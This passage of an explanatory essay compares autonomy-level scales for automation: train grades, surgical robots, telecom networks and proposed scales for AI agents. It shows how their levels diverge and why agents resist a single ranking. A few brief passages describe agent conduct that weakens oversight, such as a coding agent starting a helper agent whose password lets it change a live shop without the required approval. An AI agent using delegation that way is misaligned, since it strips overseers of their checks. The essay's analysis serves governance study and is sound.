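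Jamieson and Skraaning made the broadest criticism in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, whose subtitle suggests discarding these models altogether. They question whether the existing experiments can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and why the field's guidance depends on a model with such doubtful predictive value. This is a serious objection to using the battlefield study as a design rule, because picking pairings from a list in a simulator is much simpler than the job of a control-room crew, who have several systems and colleagues to manage.

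In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens defends the model he helped create, arguing that some simplifications and elaborations can answer several of Kaber's concerns. His case rests on the claim that more automation tends to help while it works, but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. If that holds, a designer can learn something useful from the stage and level before anyone has built the system. The battlefield results fit the prediction fairly well, although they come from the kind of experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning distrust.

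Others wanted to keep levels but give them a smaller role. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had explored intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was happening when something went wrong. By the time of the dispute, Mica Endsley was treating the level as one design choice among several. Her *From Here to Autonomy* describes an "automation conundrum," in which people get worse at supervising automation as it improves. Koopman sees the same pattern in Level 2 cars. A buyer can therefore learn from a level that a person is supervising, but not whether that person could step in successfully.

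According to Kaber's summary in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Neelam Naikar contends that levels describe who does what, but designers also need to know who *can* do what. Work often moves between people and machines as circumstances change, and a fixed level doesn't capture that. This objection bears directly on the difference between capability and permission. Missy Cummings, an automation expert and former fighter pilot, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

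Cummings's exception matters for a universal scale because such a scale is mainly for classification. As a compromise, Kaber recommends using levels near the start of a project, when engineers are working out which divisions of labour are feasible, and other methods for testing prototypes and watching people use the finished system. The critics seem right that a level number is a poor guide to designing a control room, but two companies might still be able to use the same number to describe an arrangement they have already chosen.

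### Trains, surgical robots and telecom networks

Three later scales are similar in form, each with a few numbered levels from no automation to full automation. They differ much more in who uses them and what happens as a result.

| | Train automation | Surgical robots | Telecom networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assigns the level** | The railway and its suppliers, when they specify a line | Mostly researchers | Usually the network operator |
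| **Evidence** | The division of tasks between staff and equipment, backed by safety engineering | Descriptions of what the robot does and what the surgeon decides | Scores for particular network tasks |
| **What depends on it** | Staffing, equipment and the safety case for the line | Little directly; it helps researchers compare robots and discuss regulation | Targets, investment plans and publicity |

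For trains, the international standard IEC 62290-1 defines five Grades of Automation, from 0 to 4. At Grade 2, which London's Victoria line uses, the train runs from station to station automatically while a driver closes the doors, watches for obstacles and handles emergencies. Grade 3 trains, such as those on the Docklands Light Railway, have an attendant on board but no driver. Grade 4 trains, such as those on the Dubai Metro, need no staff on board.

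The difference between these grades is easy to see and affects the railway's budget. A Grade 4 line needs another way to manage doors, obstacles and emergencies, often including platform doors. The Paris Métro cut its operating costs by 30 per cent with Grade 4.

Even so, railways have needed more distinctions than the five grades provide. Japan has a Grade 2.5, in which an attendant who is not a full driver sits in the cab, watches the track and can make an emergency stop. Amsterdam uses "2+" for trains that run at Grade 2 but turn round by themselves at the end of the line. Toronto planned one line with Grade 2 in its tunnel and Grade 4 in its maintenance yard.

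The grade also describes what a system is designed to do, and the railway may permit less automation than that. In 2017 a Delhi Metro train on an automatic trial hit a depot wall because its brakes did not apply by default. Drivers stayed in control until 2024, which delayed unattended running by seven years. In Mexico City in 2015, by contrast, a train ran with more automation than the rules allowed. The rules required manual driving in heavy rain, but the driver left the automatic system on after an instruction to turn it off, and the train ran into another at a station, injuring twelve people.

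The highest grade of train automation also doesn't guarantee a quick response to trouble. In 2023, a crane fell onto a driverless line in Taichung, Taiwan. Staff called the control centre, but activating the emergency brakes remotely would have taken 20 seconds, and the train hit the crane.

Most fully automatic trains run on isolated tracks, where the surroundings are nearly the same every day, so the grade of automation doesn't need to cover them. Mainline railways, however, have level crossings, animals and other companies' trains. In 2025, German standards bodies published a specification for operational design domains in rail, which suggests that railways will need to state operating conditions separately from the grade as automation spreads beyond metros.

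**Surgical robots.** In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, citing the levels for road vehicles as a precedent. They offered theirs as "one possible framework" to stimulate discussion (quoted in Eliot). At Level 0 the robot only follows the user's commands. At Level 1 it gives some mechanical guidance while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At Level 2 it performs specific tasks that a person starts. At Level 3 it devises strategies, and the surgeon chooses or approves one. At Level 4 it makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, and at Level 5 it performs an entire operation.

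Levels 3 to 5 of the surgical robot scale use the same adjectives as SAE's levels for cars, "conditional", "high" and "full", but with quite different meanings. A Level 3 car drives itself until it signals for a person to take over, but a Level 3 surgical robot has to wait for a person to settle the plan. A Level 4 car needs no supervision within the conditions it was designed for, whereas a doctor supervises a Level 4 surgical robot throughout. A hospital manager who knew the driving scale would overestimate the autonomy of both robots.

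Researchers have found the surgical scale useful, but a manufacturer can sell a robot without giving it a level on that scale. US regulators review surgical robots as medical devices, based on their intended use and risks.

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, published levels for autonomous networks in 2019. They also run from 0 to 5 and borrow SAE's adjectives. An assessor takes one part of network operations, such as fixing faults, and checks whether people, systems or both handle each activity in it. The activities include monitoring the network, analysing problems, deciding on a response and carrying it out, so the scale partly resembles the four-stage model.

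Many operators score themselves and set public targets. China Mobile, for example, aimed to reach Level 4 by 2025. Operators can average their scores across many tasks, so they may report a fractional level such as 3.2, which SAE would forbid. Such an average can help a company see whether it is improving from year to year. It is much less useful for comparing companies, because they may have assessed different tasks and have a reason to mark themselves generously when they publicize their scores.

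### Why some scales lasted

The train and driving scales are each based on a job whose parts people had already agreed on. Someone has to start the train, watch the track, close the doors and deal with emergencies, and the grade shows which of these tasks still need a person on board. ALFUS was meant to cover any unmanned vehicle on any mission, so its evaluators had to work out the parts of the job and their importance each time.

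A lasting scale also needs someone who has to choose a level and is then bound by that choice. A railway that orders a Grade 4 line commits itself to the equipment and staffing that go with it. A carmaker that declares a feature Level 3 tells its customers that they may stop watching the road. ALFUS had the backing of a respected public agency and described the surroundings in more detail than either of these scales, but no comparable decision depended on its overall score. This may be a better explanation than any technical fault for why ALFUS did not last, though a handful of scales is too few to be sure.

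Independent checking seems less essential for a scale to spread. Telecom operators adopted the TM Forum levels while mostly assessing themselves, and carmakers assign their own levels too. But without independent checking, different companies' levels are harder to compare, and that comparison is the main thing people want from a universal scale.

Finally, none of the scales in regular use has kept to whole-number levels. Railways use 2.5 and 2+, telecom operators use decimals, and carmakers advertise "Level 2+" over SAE's objections. People who use these scales evidently want finer distinctions than whole numbers allow.

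AI agents fit the first of these conditions badly. Driving a train involves much the same tasks in Dubai as in London, but a single agent may both answer customers and repair a database. A scale for agents can define its levels separately for each kind of job, as the railways have done for train driving, or use general stages such as analysis, decision and action. Separate definitions would be easier to apply but would produce many scales, while general stages would give one scale whose terms every company has to interpret for its own work.

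## Which scales have been proposed for AI agents, and do they agree?

People have proposed many autonomy scales for AI agents, most of them since 2025. Lassiter and Bent group several of these scales by whether they grade the user's role, the AI's role, or the tasks the AI performs. Engineers and security specialists have added scales for their own work. Levels on different scales often have similar names and numbers, but the same agent can rank near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

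### The user's role

Feng and colleagues base their five levels on what the user does while the agent works. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same at every level to show that the level is a developer's choice. In their example, the user wants help researching how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and asks the agent for help. The agent might suggest search terms or complete a line of code, but it carries out its suggestions only after the user approves them.

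At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. The user can change the agent's work freely or take over at any point.

At Level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent does most of the planning and work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to edit the work or take control directly.

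At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only about problems it cannot resolve alone, such as a failure, a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. When writing up the research, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a Level 4 agent chooses a bullet-pointed summary and asks the user to confirm.

At Level 5, the user is an *observer* who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. An agent that works alone for a week is still not at Level 5 if its user could have sent it a correction during that time.

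This scale includes user approval near both ends. At Level 1 the user approves everything the agent proposes, and at Level 4 the user approves only the most important actions. A buyer told that "a person approves the agent's actions" therefore cannot tell which of these two levels the seller means.

### The AI's role

Morris and colleagues proposed their levels in 2023 as part of a scheme for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence. Their levels describe what the AI does for the person, while those of Feng and colleagues describe what the person does for the agent. The table compares the two scales, with Morris's definitions taken largely from Lassiter and Bent.

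| Level | The AI's role (Morris and colleagues) | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No such level |
| 1 | Tool: a person fully controls the task and uses AI for mundane parts of it | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant: the AI has a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator: the person and the AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Consultant |
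| 4 | Expert: the AI drives the interaction, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does some subtasks | Approver |
| 5 | Agent: the AI is fully autonomous | Observer |

The "consultant" is the AI at Morris's Level 2 and the human at Feng's Level 3. The same is true of "collaborator", with the level numbers swapped. A buyer told that a product works "at consultant level" could therefore expect either software that waits for questions or software that runs the project and occasionally asks for advice.

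Morris and colleagues also reserve the word "agent" for Level 5. Lassiter and Bent point out that this differs from the usual meaning, since most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Almost every product that companies now sell as an agent would rank below Level 5 on Morris's scale.

The two groups also differ on how capability relates to autonomy. Morris and colleagues hold that more capable AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible, though they accept that a lower level may suit some tasks better. Feng and colleagues stress that powerful models are useful at every level. These positions are fairly close in practice, because both groups leave the final choice of level to people.

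### The range of tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE driving levels to agents in general. They call whoever directs the agent its "principal", usually a person or a group of people. Their levels are:

- **A.0, no autonomy.** The system depends entirely on the principal and can act only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1, restricted autonomy.** The system can do a single automated task. Everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight.
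- **A.2, partial autonomy.** The system can do a range of tasks, but the principal has to stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time.
- **A.3, intermediate autonomy.** The system does most tasks independently and relies on the principal's input for "critical determinations".
- **A.4, high autonomy.** The system does all tasks independently in certain circumstances. The principal maintains oversight for when those circumstances don't hold.
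- **A.5, full autonomy.** The system does all tasks without oversight or control.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy (A.5) undesirable unless the system is contained, well aligned and significantly limited in what it can do.

This scale is hard to apply because it refers to an agent's "tasks", and agents have no agreed list of tasks like the one SAE drew up for driving. The calculator agent, for example, does a single automated task, which suggests A.1, but it does all of its tasks without supervision, which suggests A.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the breadth of an agent's abilities separately, under "generality", so they may not want breadth to count towards autonomy as well, but their definition of A.1 seems to count it.

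The scale Mitchell and colleagues propose in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) falls outside these three groups. Its levels rise as the user provides less input and the developers write less of the code. An agent could therefore become more autonomous without any change its user would notice, if its developers let the model make decisions they used to program.

### Scales from practitioners

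The practitioners' scales are more concrete, since they are meant mostly for people who have to set up an agent and deal with the results.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels of autonomy for companies to use. Jim Reavis runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and offers the levels as a draft for its members to discuss. At Level 0 the AI only gives information. At Level 1 it can act, but a person approves each action. At Level 2 a person approves a whole plan, such as the reorganisation of a body of code, and the AI then carries it out. At Level 3 the AI makes its own decisions within set boundaries, such as approving expenses of up to $1,000, and refers anything else to a person. At Level 4 it works across a broad area while people watch and step in when something looks wrong. At Level 5 it sets its own goals and may modify its own behaviour,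 which Reavis considers unsuitable for any company today.

Reavis wants software to enforce these boundaries. A policy that restricts an agent to test systems does very little if the agent also has a working password for the live ones. He also suggests that more senior people authorise higher levels, from the owner of the business process at Level 1 to executives at Level 4.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) is more concerned with people who run many agents at once. He argues that most debates about autonomy confuse "agency", which is how far a single agent can go alone, with "orchestration", which is how well someone can coordinate many agents. An engineer might have one agent that pursues a goal all night, or twenty that each do a small job and report back. Feng and colleagues use "agency" to mean the reach of an agent's tools.

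Having separated the two measures, Osmani then puts both on a single ladder:

- **Level 0:** the agent makes suggestions and a person decides whether to use them.
- **Level 1:** the agent edits files and runs commands, but asks before doing anything consequential.
- **Level 2:** a person hands over a bounded task and stays nearby, mostly uninvolved.
- **Level 3:** the agent works towards a measurable goal until it meets a stopping condition.
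- **Level 4:** many agents work in parallel on separate parts of a job.
- **Level 5:** a managing agent hands out work, checks the results and brings in people when something goes wrong.

The first four of these levels describe increasing independence, but the last two mostly describe increasing numbers of agents, so twenty cautious agents working in parallel could rank above one very independent agent. Osmani accepts that a good day's engineering will involve several levels, and his scale seems better suited to describing how someone works than to labelling a product.

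PostHog, a software company, grades the task rather than the agent. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, Yoon (2026) compares trusting an agent because its model has improved to skipping your seatbelt because you bought a nicer car. Yoon sets the level by how easily someone can check the work and undo a mistake.

| | Costly to undo | Cheap to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to check** | Level 0: the agent assists | Level 1: a human stays in the loop |
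| **Easy to check** | Level 2: a person delegates, with a final safety check | Level 3: the agent works by itself |

One engineer at PostHog had to change an assumption built into all of the company's feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on or off for particular customers. Automated checks could not reliably find every use of it, and a mistake would have affected live customers. The engineer did the central part by hand, at Level 0, and gave the less critical parts to agents. A colleague worked at Level 2 to rewrite the company's SQL parser, which reads database queries, and barely looked at the agent's code because a program could check its output. But the parser affects every query at PostHog, so the new version first ran alongside the old one and then replaced it in stages.

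The same agent could have done both jobs, so this scale doesn't give the agent itself a level. The ranking also depends on a judgement, because the two yes-or-no questions produce four kinds of task but don't determine their order. PostHog ranks an easily checked task where mistakes are serious above a hard-to-check task where they are minor. It evidently cares more about checking, but another company could reasonably swap Levels 1 and 2.

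### One coding agent on six scales

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix faults in its online shop. An engineer gives the agent a fault report. The agent plans the repair, edits the code and runs the tests on its own, but it asks the engineer before changing the live system that customers use. The levels in the table come from applying the six proposals' definitions to this agent, because none of the proposals rates it.

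| Scale | Level | What decides it | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (1–5) | 4 | The user only has to resolve blockers, including sign-off on "consequential actions" | Level 3 if the agent also consults the engineer about preferences |
| Morris and colleagues (0–5) | 4 | The AI drives the work and the person gives guidance and feedback | Level 2 if an assessor stresses that the agent starts only when a person invokes it |
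| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (0–5) | 3 | The agent does most tasks alone but needs input for "critical determinations" | Level 4 if work outside production counts as the "certain circumstances" in which it does everything |
| Reavis (0–5) | 3 | The agent decides for itself within a boundary and refers production changes to a person | Level 2 if the engineer has to approve the plan first |
| Osmani (0–5) | 1 | The agent asks before "anything consequential" | Level 2 if an assessor gives more weight to the engineer handing over a whole task |
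| Yoon (0–3) | 2 | Tests can check the repair, but a faulty release is costly to undo | Level 0 for a repair that tests cannot check |

The results range from 1 to 4. A little of this spread comes from different numbering, since Feng's scale has no Level 0 and PostHog's stops at 3, but most of it comes from different definitions.

Feng's and Osmani's scales are furthest apart, though both use the word "consequential" to decide an agent's level. Feng and colleagues put an agent that asks before consequential actions at Level 4, one step from the top, because they use the lower levels for closer kinds of involvement. Osmani puts the same agent at Level 1, one step from the bottom, because the higher levels are for longer unsupervised work and for groups of agents.

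The word "consequential" is also vague. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. One company might count every file deletion as consequential and send its engineers fifty approval requests a day, while another counts only new releases. Both would meet the definition, although their engineers would have very different jobs.

Reavis's scale is the easiest to apply here, because his examples of boundaries include allowing an agent to work on development systems but not on production. Two assessors with access to the agent's permissions would probably agree on Level 3. But Level 3 is broad enough to include both an agent that can spend $10 without asking and one that can spend $10 million, since both make decisions within a boundary. Reavis acknowledges that the risk at Level 3 depends heavily on where the boundaries are.

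The scales can't be converted into one another the way Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit, because they put agents in different orders. Feng and colleagues would probably place the calculator agent at least as high as the coding agent, because it works without supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would place it at A.1, two levels below the coding agent, if they counted it as doing a single automated task.

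### Are the scales converging?

There are some signs that researchers are settling on the user's role as the basis for autonomy levels. Liu and colleagues use Feng's five levels to assess the risk of companies' agents, treating Levels 1 and 2 as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework in which an agent earns autonomy gradually, describes its structure as consistent with Feng's approach. Lassiter and Bent also classify the OECD's levels as centred on the user.

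Even these adopters have changed how the levels work. Liu and colleagues add a separate three-point autonomy rating, so an assessor rates autonomy twice. The added rating depends on whether a person approves every action, can intervene, or has no real-time oversight. They also put every Level 5 agent in the highest of their three risk tiers, even if it can only do arithmetic. Feng and colleagues kept autonomy separate from what an agent's tools can affect, but Liu and colleagues let a high enough level determine the risk tier regardless of the tools.

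*The Digital Apprentice* assigns a level of autonomy to each of an agent's skills. An agent might be free to sort invoices but still need approval to pay them. A skill moves up a level only when there is evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation. If quality drops, the system automatically moves the skill down. Describing such an agent with Feng's levels would therefore require a level for each skill rather than one for the whole agent.

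Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes a different scale, with six levels from no autonomy to full autonomy in all conditions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this scale to a group of agents that could send email, manage files and run commands on a computer. It places them at Level 2 because they could complete well-defined subtasks on their own. Level 3 would have required them to recognise when a situation was beyond their competence and hand it to a person, which the paper says they could not do reliably.

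That requirement concerns what an agent is able to do, so the shop's coding agent has no clear place on Mirsky's scale. The agent may ask before changing production because it recognises the limits of its competence, or because the harness blocks the command until someone clicks "approve", and the engineer sees the same request either way. The reason doesn't affect the agent's level on Feng's scale, but it could separate Level 2 from Level 3 on Mirsky's.

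Researchers in some fields are also building their own scales. *Data Agents* (2026) presents database researchers with a scale for agents that manage and analyse data, running from Level 0 to Level 5, and cites the SAE levels as a precedent. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes only three levels for medical agents, and its Level 2 means something different. A Level 1 medical agent might draft a report for a clinician to confirm. A Level 2 agent breaks up a task and uses specialised tools on its own, but a clinician reviews the output before acting on it. No current system fully reaches Level 3.

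*ASTELD* (2026) classifies eight agent platforms using six measures, only one of which covers autonomy and human control. It builds on six earlier classifications, including a five-level autonomy scale from the organisation Interface EU. Those classifications do not include the scales by Feng, Morris, or Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

The scales agree most clearly on numbering. Those from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Reavis, Mirsky and Osmani all run from 0 to 5, as SAE's does. They don't agree on what the numbers mean, even at Level 5. Reavis's Level 5 system sets its own goals, while Osmani's works within human-defined goals and policies and calls on people for exceptions. Reavis puts exception handling at Level 4. The shared numbering may make misunderstandings more likely, since two people can both say "Level 5" with no reason to suspect they mean different things.

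### Would two people choose the same level?

A scale could differ from all the others and still be useful if different people applied it in the same way. Reavis, Osmani, and Feng and colleagues do not report testing whether people apply their scales consistently. Reavis lists how to verify a system's level and what an audit would look like as open questions. Osmani suggests that engineers review their last ten tasks and record the level they used, but an engineer working alone could apply the definitions consistently and still differ from everyone else. Liu and colleagues let the person filling in the assessment pick the level from Feng's scale that seems most appropriate.

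The test itself would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several assessors the same descriptions of agents, have them choose levels separately, and compare the results. They would need to allow for agreement by luck, which is common when a scale has only five or six levels. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two assessors, does this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

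Suppose two assessors agree on 14 of 20 agents, or 70 per cent, and chance would produce 30 per cent agreement. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For ranked levels, researchers often use a weighted version, in which confusing Level 1 with Level 4 lowers the score more than confusing Level 3 with Level 4.

Such a test would distinguish unclear definitions from differences between scales. If assessors using Osmani's scale split between Levels 1 and 2 for the shop's coding agent, that scale's definitions need to be clearer. If they all choose Level 1 on Osmani's scale and Level 4 on Feng's, both sets of definitions are clear enough, and a company only has to state which scale it is using.

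## Can an AI agent's autonomy be put on a single line?

Even if assessors apply a scale consistently, the agents they rank may have no natural order. SAE's driving levels form a ranking up to Level 4 because each level transfers another part of the same job from the driver to the system. Many scales for AI agents copy this design. Whether they can rank agents depends on how closely the agents' work resembles driving and, where it doesn't, on whether something else puts the agents in order.

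### Does the comparison with driving hold?

The driving scale relies on several facts about driving. Driving is one bounded task, and the system takes it over from one person, the driver. Cars share roads and traffic rules. A manufacturer fixes the car's design, and people agree on what counts as a safe stop.

Driving is a bounded task partly because SAE International left out decisions about whether, when and where to travel. AI agents often make the equivalent of those decisions. An agent asked to find out why sales fell in March chooses which explanations to test and which data to open, and decides when it has an answer. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for financial firms, points out that agents also choose their tools while they work, and may take different actions when given the same instructions twice. It is therefore hard to list an agent's subtasks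 in advance, as SAE did with steering and braking. But some agents do have a bounded task, such as sorting invoices into six folders, which is at least as well defined as parking a car. A scale like SAE's would suit an agent that did nothing else.

The analogy also depends on there being one driver, whereas the online shop's coding agent takes over work from the engineer who writes a repair, the colleague who reviews it and the manager who approves its release. If the agent writes and reviews repairs but cannot release them, its level depends on whose job the assessor has in mind. One person's role can also change within a session, while a Level 2 driving feature doesn't become Level 3 partway through a journey. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped work without an interruption from the user, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and to get approval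 or confirmation before acting in 11 per cent. Under Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user is a consultant in the first case and an approver in the second.

Roads in Leeds and Bristol have the same signs and traffic laws, so a car's behaviour in one city is a fair guide to its behaviour in the other. Companies' computer systems have no such common standard. Engineers are building part of one through protocols that give agents a standard way to find tools, call them and pass work to each other. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews these protocols. But a protocol standardises the form of a command much more than its consequences, so the same "delete" request could remove a scratch file at one company and a customer's records at another.

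The analogy with cars is weakest on who makes the design choices. A carmaker designs a feature, assigns its level and sells the same feature to many buyers. With AI agents, the deployer makes many of those choices. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that agents for businesses move from Level 1–2 in design to Level 3–5 in deployment. A customer would therefore learn very little from a design-stage label about the agent it has deployed.

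The agent can also change after the deployer has set it up. Narayanan and Nagaraj observe that the company supplying the underlying model releases new versions on its own schedule, so an agent that a bank tested yesterday may be running on a different model today. The agent can change even when the model stays the same. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the largest gains in reliability to what surrounds the model, such as stored memories, reusable instructions and the harness. An agent that keeps notes on past jobs may behave differently next month even if nobody has changed its settings. Carmakers update their software too, but they issue the updates themselves and can reconsider the car's automation level at the same time.

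Unlike a car, an agent can also start other agents. Suppose the coding agent has to ask an engineer before it changes the live shop, but it can start a helper agent that has its own password and no such rule. The coding agent's level would be accurate but badly misleading, because the helper could change the shop without asking. Safin and Balta treat delegation to other agents as a deliberate way of raising autonomy, since it replaces a person who used to handle part of the work. An assessor therefore has to decide whether a level describes one agent alone or also covers every agent it can start.

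Finally, a car in trouble can usually stop. SAE International allows for a stop in the lane, a stop on the shoulder or a return to the depot, all of which leave the vehicle stable and stationary. An agent that only reads files can also stop at any moment without harm, but one that is halfway through moving customer accounts to a new database may do more damage by stopping than by carrying on. Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API, the service that lets other companies build on its models, appeared irreversible, which suggests that many agents could stop safely most of the time. But Anthropic judged each action separately, and a long series of reversible changes may still be very hard to undo.

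Engineers can often create a safe stopping point by having the agent save its changes as drafts or pending records, which Safin and Balta rate as easy to undo. The agent also has to recognise that it should stop, which the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably do.

An agent's safety can depend more on how well its fallback works than on its autonomy level. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adapts the driving levels into five tiers, T0 to T4, defined by the agent's role and by what happens when it cannot continue. It warns that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an unreliable person.

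The analogy with driving works fairly well for an agent with a narrow job, a fixed configuration and work that is easy to undo, but poorly for the general-purpose agents that people most want to compare.

### What makes one agent more autonomous than another?

If agents have no single job to hand over step by step, a ranking needs some other basis. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a November paper on agents that run computing infrastructure, give autonomy at least five dimensions:

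- how long the agent's tasks last
- how broad its action space is
- how open its environment is
- how much authority people have delegated to it
- whether it can create further agents

They avoid assigning a single level of autonomy, except where a deployment framework defines one, because risk comes from combinations of these dimensions. Yet they then number the agents in their own scenarios from A0 to A4. An A0 agent only makes recommendations. An A1 agent uses approved tools within narrow quotas, and an A2 agent carries out longer tasks with periodic checks by a person. An A3 agent changes live systems and delegates subtasks. An A4 agent can, for example, create lasting services or change how other agents receive authority.

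A single level is convenient shorthand as long as the dimensions rise together, and even people who reject one seem to find it hard to do without. But an agent that changes live systems and cannot delegate meets only half the description of A3. An agent that reads the open internet unsupervised for a week and cannot change anything has no obvious place on the scale.

Some of the five dimensions, such as the breadth of the action space, are not part of autonomy in the narrow sense. Sahoo and Shenk use the word more broadly, as many people do, and the broader meaning makes agents harder to rank.

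Suppose an assessor rates two agents, X and Y, on several dimensions. X ranks above Y without dispute only if X *dominates* Y, meaning it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If X is higher on some dimensions and Y on others, their ranking depends on which dimensions matter more, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

Here are two agents with ratings from 1 to 5:

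| | Supervision-free operation | Action space | Duration | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent X** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Agent Y** | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

X could be the calculator agent, which works all night with one harmless tool. Y could be a finance department assistant that works for a few minutes at a time and consults its user often, but can reach most of the company's systems and send payments. Neither dominates the other, because X works for longer but Y has more powerful tools.

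A weighted average will put them in order. With equal weights of 0.25, Y comes out ahead:

- X = (5 + 1 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.75
- Y = (2 + 5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 4 = 3.25

Someone who cares mainly about supervision might use weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 instead:

- X = 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7
- Y = 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.8

The order flips, although neither agent has changed. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, X moves ahead when supervision-free operation gets more than 5/14 (about 36 per cent) of the total. It would be hard to justify choosing 30 per cent over 40 per cent.

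Equal weights aren't neutral, because they imply that a step from 1 to 2 in action space matters as much as a step from 1 to 2 in irreversibility. Averaging also treats every step as the same size, although the ratings are only ordinal.

Real agents raise the same difficulty, because one group of actions can score higher than another on autonomy but lower on risk. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk and autonomy of nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Automated checks on whether a system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving sodium and reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

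Anthropic published ten such examples, which make 45 pairs, and one example dominates the other in only 16 of them. Anthropic chose the examples because they were extreme on one score or the other, so domination is probably more common among agent actions in general. Some of the actions may also have been simulations.

### How often does one agent clearly outrank another?

Each extra dimension gives people another reason to disagree about the order. Suppose the ratings are continuous, so that two agents never tie, and the dimensions are independent of each other. On any one dimension, X has a one in two chance of being higher. The chance that X is higher on all *k* dimensions is (1/2)^k, and Y has the same chance. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore:

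P = 2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k)

This gives one in two for two dimensions, one in eight for four, and one in sixteen for the five that Sahoo and Shenk list. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, reach the same formula for engineering problems with several competing goals.

Whole-number ratings make it more likely that one agent dominates the other, because agents can tie on some dimensions. With four dimensions, and every rating from 1 to 5 equally likely, the chance is about 26 per cent, which still leaves nearly three pairs in four without an undisputed order.

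Allmendinger and colleagues also measured the share of options in their test problems that no other option dominated. It was less than 5 per cent with two goals, about half with seven, and more than 99 per cent with 20. Their options were strings of binary digits, not AI agents, but describing agents in more detail likewise makes an undisputed ranking less likely.

Dimensions of autonomy are unlikely to be independent, however. If people give long jobs mainly to agents that work unsupervised, the agent with longer jobs will usually also be the less supervised one. This positive correlation raises the chance that one agent dominates. When all the dimensions rise and fall together, every pair of agents has an undisputed order and a single number is enough. If four ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and every pair of dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one agent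 dominates is two in five, compared with one in eight for independent dimensions. Negative correlation lowers the chance below one in eight.

The evidence on which kind of correlation is more common is mixed. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of agent actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones. Harder work therefore seems to come with less supervision, at least among its customers. But organisations also have good reason to trade one dimension against another. Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should have less reach, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. Companies that follow this safety advice will have many agents like X and Y and few that are high on every dimension, which may make their agents harder to rank.

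A single line is much more likely to work for similar agents. Two coding agents with the same tools and the same job will tie on most dimensions, so their order may depend only on how often each one consults a person. The difficulty is mainly with a universal scale, which also has to cover the calculator agent and the finance assistant.

### Ways to keep a single level

One reply is to grade only the human's role, as Feng and colleagues do. X then ranks above Y, and nobody has to choose weights for action space or irreversibility. This approach also fits the narrow meaning of autonomy.

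A reader who takes a high autonomy level to mean high risk will worry about X, which can only do arithmetic, and not about Y, which can send payments.

The human's role also has more than one part. One agent might ask before every payment but otherwise work unwatched, while another never asks but has a person watching it continuously who can stop it. To rank them, someone still has to decide which agent involves people more. Even so, this is probably the best reply for buyers and sellers, who mainly need to know what the people around an agent will have to do.

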